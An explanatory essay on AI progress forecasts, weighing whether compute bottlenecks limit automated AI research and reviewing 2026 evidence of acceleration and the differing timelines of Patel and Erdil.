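The most common objection is that researchers have to test new ideas, and tests need compute. Suppose half of the remaining four years is spent waiting for experiments. Even if AI did all the thinking instantly, the waiting would still take two years, and continual learning would arrive in 2030 instead of 2028.

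### Whether research labor can replace compute

A shortage of compute would slow automated research less if extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. For example, more careful researchers might learn the same thing from fewer or smaller runs. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another.

Suppose that a company's research effort depends equally on labor and compute, and that AI greatly increases the labor while compute stays fixed. With the formula economists normally use, total research effort grows by these factors:

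| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labor | 10,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labor can produce any amount of research effort even when compute is fixed. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the fixed supply of compute limits how much effort additional labor can produce. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, even an infinite number of researchers would only double research effort.

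Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how the amount of compute a company uses per researcher changes when the price of compute falls relative to wages. If that relative price halves, a company with an elasticity of 2.58 will use about six times as much compute per researcher (2 to the power 2.58), while a company with an elasticity of zero will use the same amount.

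They analyzed the data in two ways, which gave opposite answers:

- Counting compute in operations, they found an elasticity of 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had bought far more of it per employee. This looks like substitution.
- Counting compute in experiments close to the size of the largest models, they found an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but statistically this one can't be distinguished from zero. Models had grown so much that each such experiment became more expensive even though compute became cheaper. Companies paid for the experiments anyway, which suggests that researchers could not do without them.

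The choice between these answers makes a large difference to what happens after automation. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at this rate:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *F* is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ allows for the inefficiency of many researchers working at the same time. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so labor grows in proportion to *A*. If labor can replace compute, *F* eventually grows in proportion to *A* too, and the rate of improvement is proportional to A^(φ+λ). Progress then becomes explosive if φ + λ exceeds 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible.

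If labor cannot replace compute, *F* stops growing, and progress becomes explosive only if φ alone is greater than 1. But with φ that high, a fixed number of human researchers could already cause an explosion, which the authors find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, so the second estimate could be badly wrong, as they acknowledge. The first estimate is doubtful because it changed a great deal when they allowed for the size of the largest models, which should not have happened if only the number of operations mattered.

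Other evidence somewhat supports the second way of counting. If the most valuable new methods are scale-dependent, like the Transformer, a company can't find out how good they are from small experiments. However, a clever researcher may be able to predict the result of a large experiment from several small ones, and Whitfill and Wu's data end before AI systems contributed much to such work.

### What happens if compute growth slows

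In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast METR's "time horizon" assuming that compute is the only input that matters for research. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time, and it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In this model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms, and improving algorithms requires experiments, which also use compute. If ideas get harder to find at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithmic quality eventually becomes proportional to that of experimental compute. A compute slowdown therefore slows both training compute growth and algorithmic progress, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The doubling time would rise from seven months to fourteen. Going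 from tasks that take one working day to tasks that take one working month, about 20 times longer, would take five years instead of two and a half.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Under those projections, AI reaches a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

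Part of the forecasting model was tested on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. Their time horizons increased with compute roughly as the forecasting model predicts, but leveled off somewhat among the largest models. This supports the assumed link between compute and task length, but it does not test whether research depends on compute alone.

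Because of that last assumption, the model rules out a software-only takeoff, in which AI researchers keep improving AI without additional chips. Whitfill and colleagues say so, and describe their forecast as valid only until such a takeoff begins. In an appendix, they add researchers as a second input. This doesn't change the result if growth in the number of researchers slows along with growth in compute, but the delay is shorter if AI multiplies the number of researchers just as compute growth slows.

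*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close AI is to such a takeoff. It defines a "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in compute or human staff. The paper calculates that, for this to happen, each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, it estimates that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though it has been increasing.

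Over ten points, a gain of 9% per point makes research 2.4 times as productive, and a gain of 15% makes it 4 times as productive. So AI can already bring the date forward without reaching the threshold. But below the threshold, the growth rate of algorithmic progress falls over time unless companies keep adding compute or people. Both percentages are rough, and their inputs may be getting less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

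### What sped up by 2026, and why

Several organizations looked for an acceleration in AI progress in 2026. An acceleration would support Kokotajlo's argument if it happened because AI was doing more of the research, but not if it happened because people had found a better method or bought more chips.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of ability: its own index, METR's time horizon, a combination of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On the first three measures, the best fit was one straight line for models that reason before answering and another for models that don't. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

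WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. The other measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

This acceleration began in 2024, when AI agents were not yet good enough to do much research. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models but can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and the extra compute that both require. The acceleration is good evidence that a new idea can speed up progress on checkable tasks, but this idea came from people rather than AI.

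*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) addresses AI's contribution more directly. METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data and, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), spent three months inside the company. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

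If the growth rate of effective compute, in orders of magnitude per year, likewise doubled and stayed doubled, the corrected forecast would reach Cotra's medium-horizon anchor around the start of 2029 instead of early 2031.

But outsiders can't check METR's explanation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that OpenAI and Anthropic got the same boost from reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic got it later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI research assistance had added a second acceleration, we might expect the leading edge of the industry to have sped up twice, but it has not.

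Another forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, drew new trend lines through METR's published graph. A single jump, probably at Anthropic's larger Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data well. Part of the apparent speedup would then come from training a larger model. The public data are too sparse to choose between these explanations, and nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI's help.

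*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, which separated the model's research judgment from its coding ability. Twenty-four human experts also took part. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each problem. AI models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

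This bears on the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. When they count large experiments, they include a multiplier, assumed constant, for how much a company can learn from smaller ones. If AI keeps raising this multiplier, the same chips produce more useful results, and compute limits research less. But a single 2.3-fold gain equals only about eight months of growth in physical compute, so how much AI can relieve the bottleneck depends on how long the doubling continues. Results on eight test problems also don't show whether a model would recognize a new kind of learning method, which Sutskever and Patel think is missing.

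OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the rate that Cotra and Denain measured before February 2026, but less than five months at the rate since then.

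These numbers are less certain than they look. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for this. The test set is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely.

If the acceleration is real, training models to reason can't directly explain it. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives Anthropic's own loss curve. Nostalgebraist's explanation for Anthropic therefore doesn't work for OpenAI's loss. The remaining explanations are larger training runs, better data and better methods, and the curve doesn't show who found the methods. The forum user gw attributes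 the drop to two years of accumulated human research, and cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from March 2026 in similar terms. gw argues that any other explanation has to do better than this one, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

Loss and capability also improve at different rates. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 149 for capability, against 127 for GPT-4o. In 2026, loss fell much faster while broad measures of capability stayed on their earlier trend. METR has suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use long answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Until someone explains the gap, loss falling seven times faster is not a reason to expect AGI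 seven times sooner.

Pachocki thinks that many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027, as they did in mathematics, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

### Patel and Erdil

Patel came to the same view in November 2026. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he had called himself moderately bearish about the short term. He argued that if companies were close to building a system that learns like a person, it would make little sense to keep training models on one checkable skill after another. In early 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

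He gives two main reasons. AI has advanced very quickly in fields with checkable answers, above all mathematics, and he thinks it will do the same in AI research. He also cites METR's work at Anthropic as evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. He expects that once AI can do the research, it will compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

His comparison with mathematics is strong in one respect, because researchers can score many improvements to AI automatically, for example by measuring the reduction in loss. But a computer can check a proof with little compute, whereas scoring a new training method may require a large training run. The comparison therefore depends partly on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu could not determine.

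Patel still thinks that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, which is why his timelines were long in 2025. He repeated this on November 24 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, and said it would be naive to expect GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. He changed his date because he now expects AI to find the missing ideas, as Kokotajlo had argued in reply to his first essay.

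The researcher Ege Erdil saw the same evidence and kept a median of 2040 for full automation. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports Erdil's forecasts from a discussion with Kokotajlo on November 27. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that society needs a plan either way. Erdil also expects rapid near-term progress. He thinks that by 2027 AI will beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry about as fast as a person.

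Erdil's earlier research gives reasons to doubt a quick takeoff. In 2024 he and his colleagues estimated how much software improves with more research. Whitfill and Wu read the results as mixed, with an explosion possible if AI labor can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that software progress would not accelerate without a further feedback loop, such as AI doing the research. They also cite Erdil's later work when discussing the possibility that a lack of good data will hold AI back.

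Part of the gap between 2030 and 2040 exists because the two men are forecasting different events. An AI system could match the best expert in every field years before AI had taken over every job, because companies would still have to build robots and data centers, and governments might restrict their use. But Erdil's 20% estimate is for an event close to the one Patel forecasts, so they disagree about more than how fast the economy will adopt AI.

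Patel's forecast requires automated research to keep speeding up without a matching increase in experimental compute, and the gains to spread from AI research to every other field. Cunningham and colleagues treat the second step as a separate question, because AI could become extremely good at improving its own training without getting much better at work whose results are hard to check. A 20% chance before 2029 makes sense for someone who thinks at least one of these steps will probably fail or take longer.

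The evidence from 2026 is mostly about the first step. It comes from programming, mathematics and AI research, where Erdil also expects fast progress. Patel's bet about his taxes would be a better test of the second step, since doing them involves a week of chasing people for invoices and judging which expenses count.
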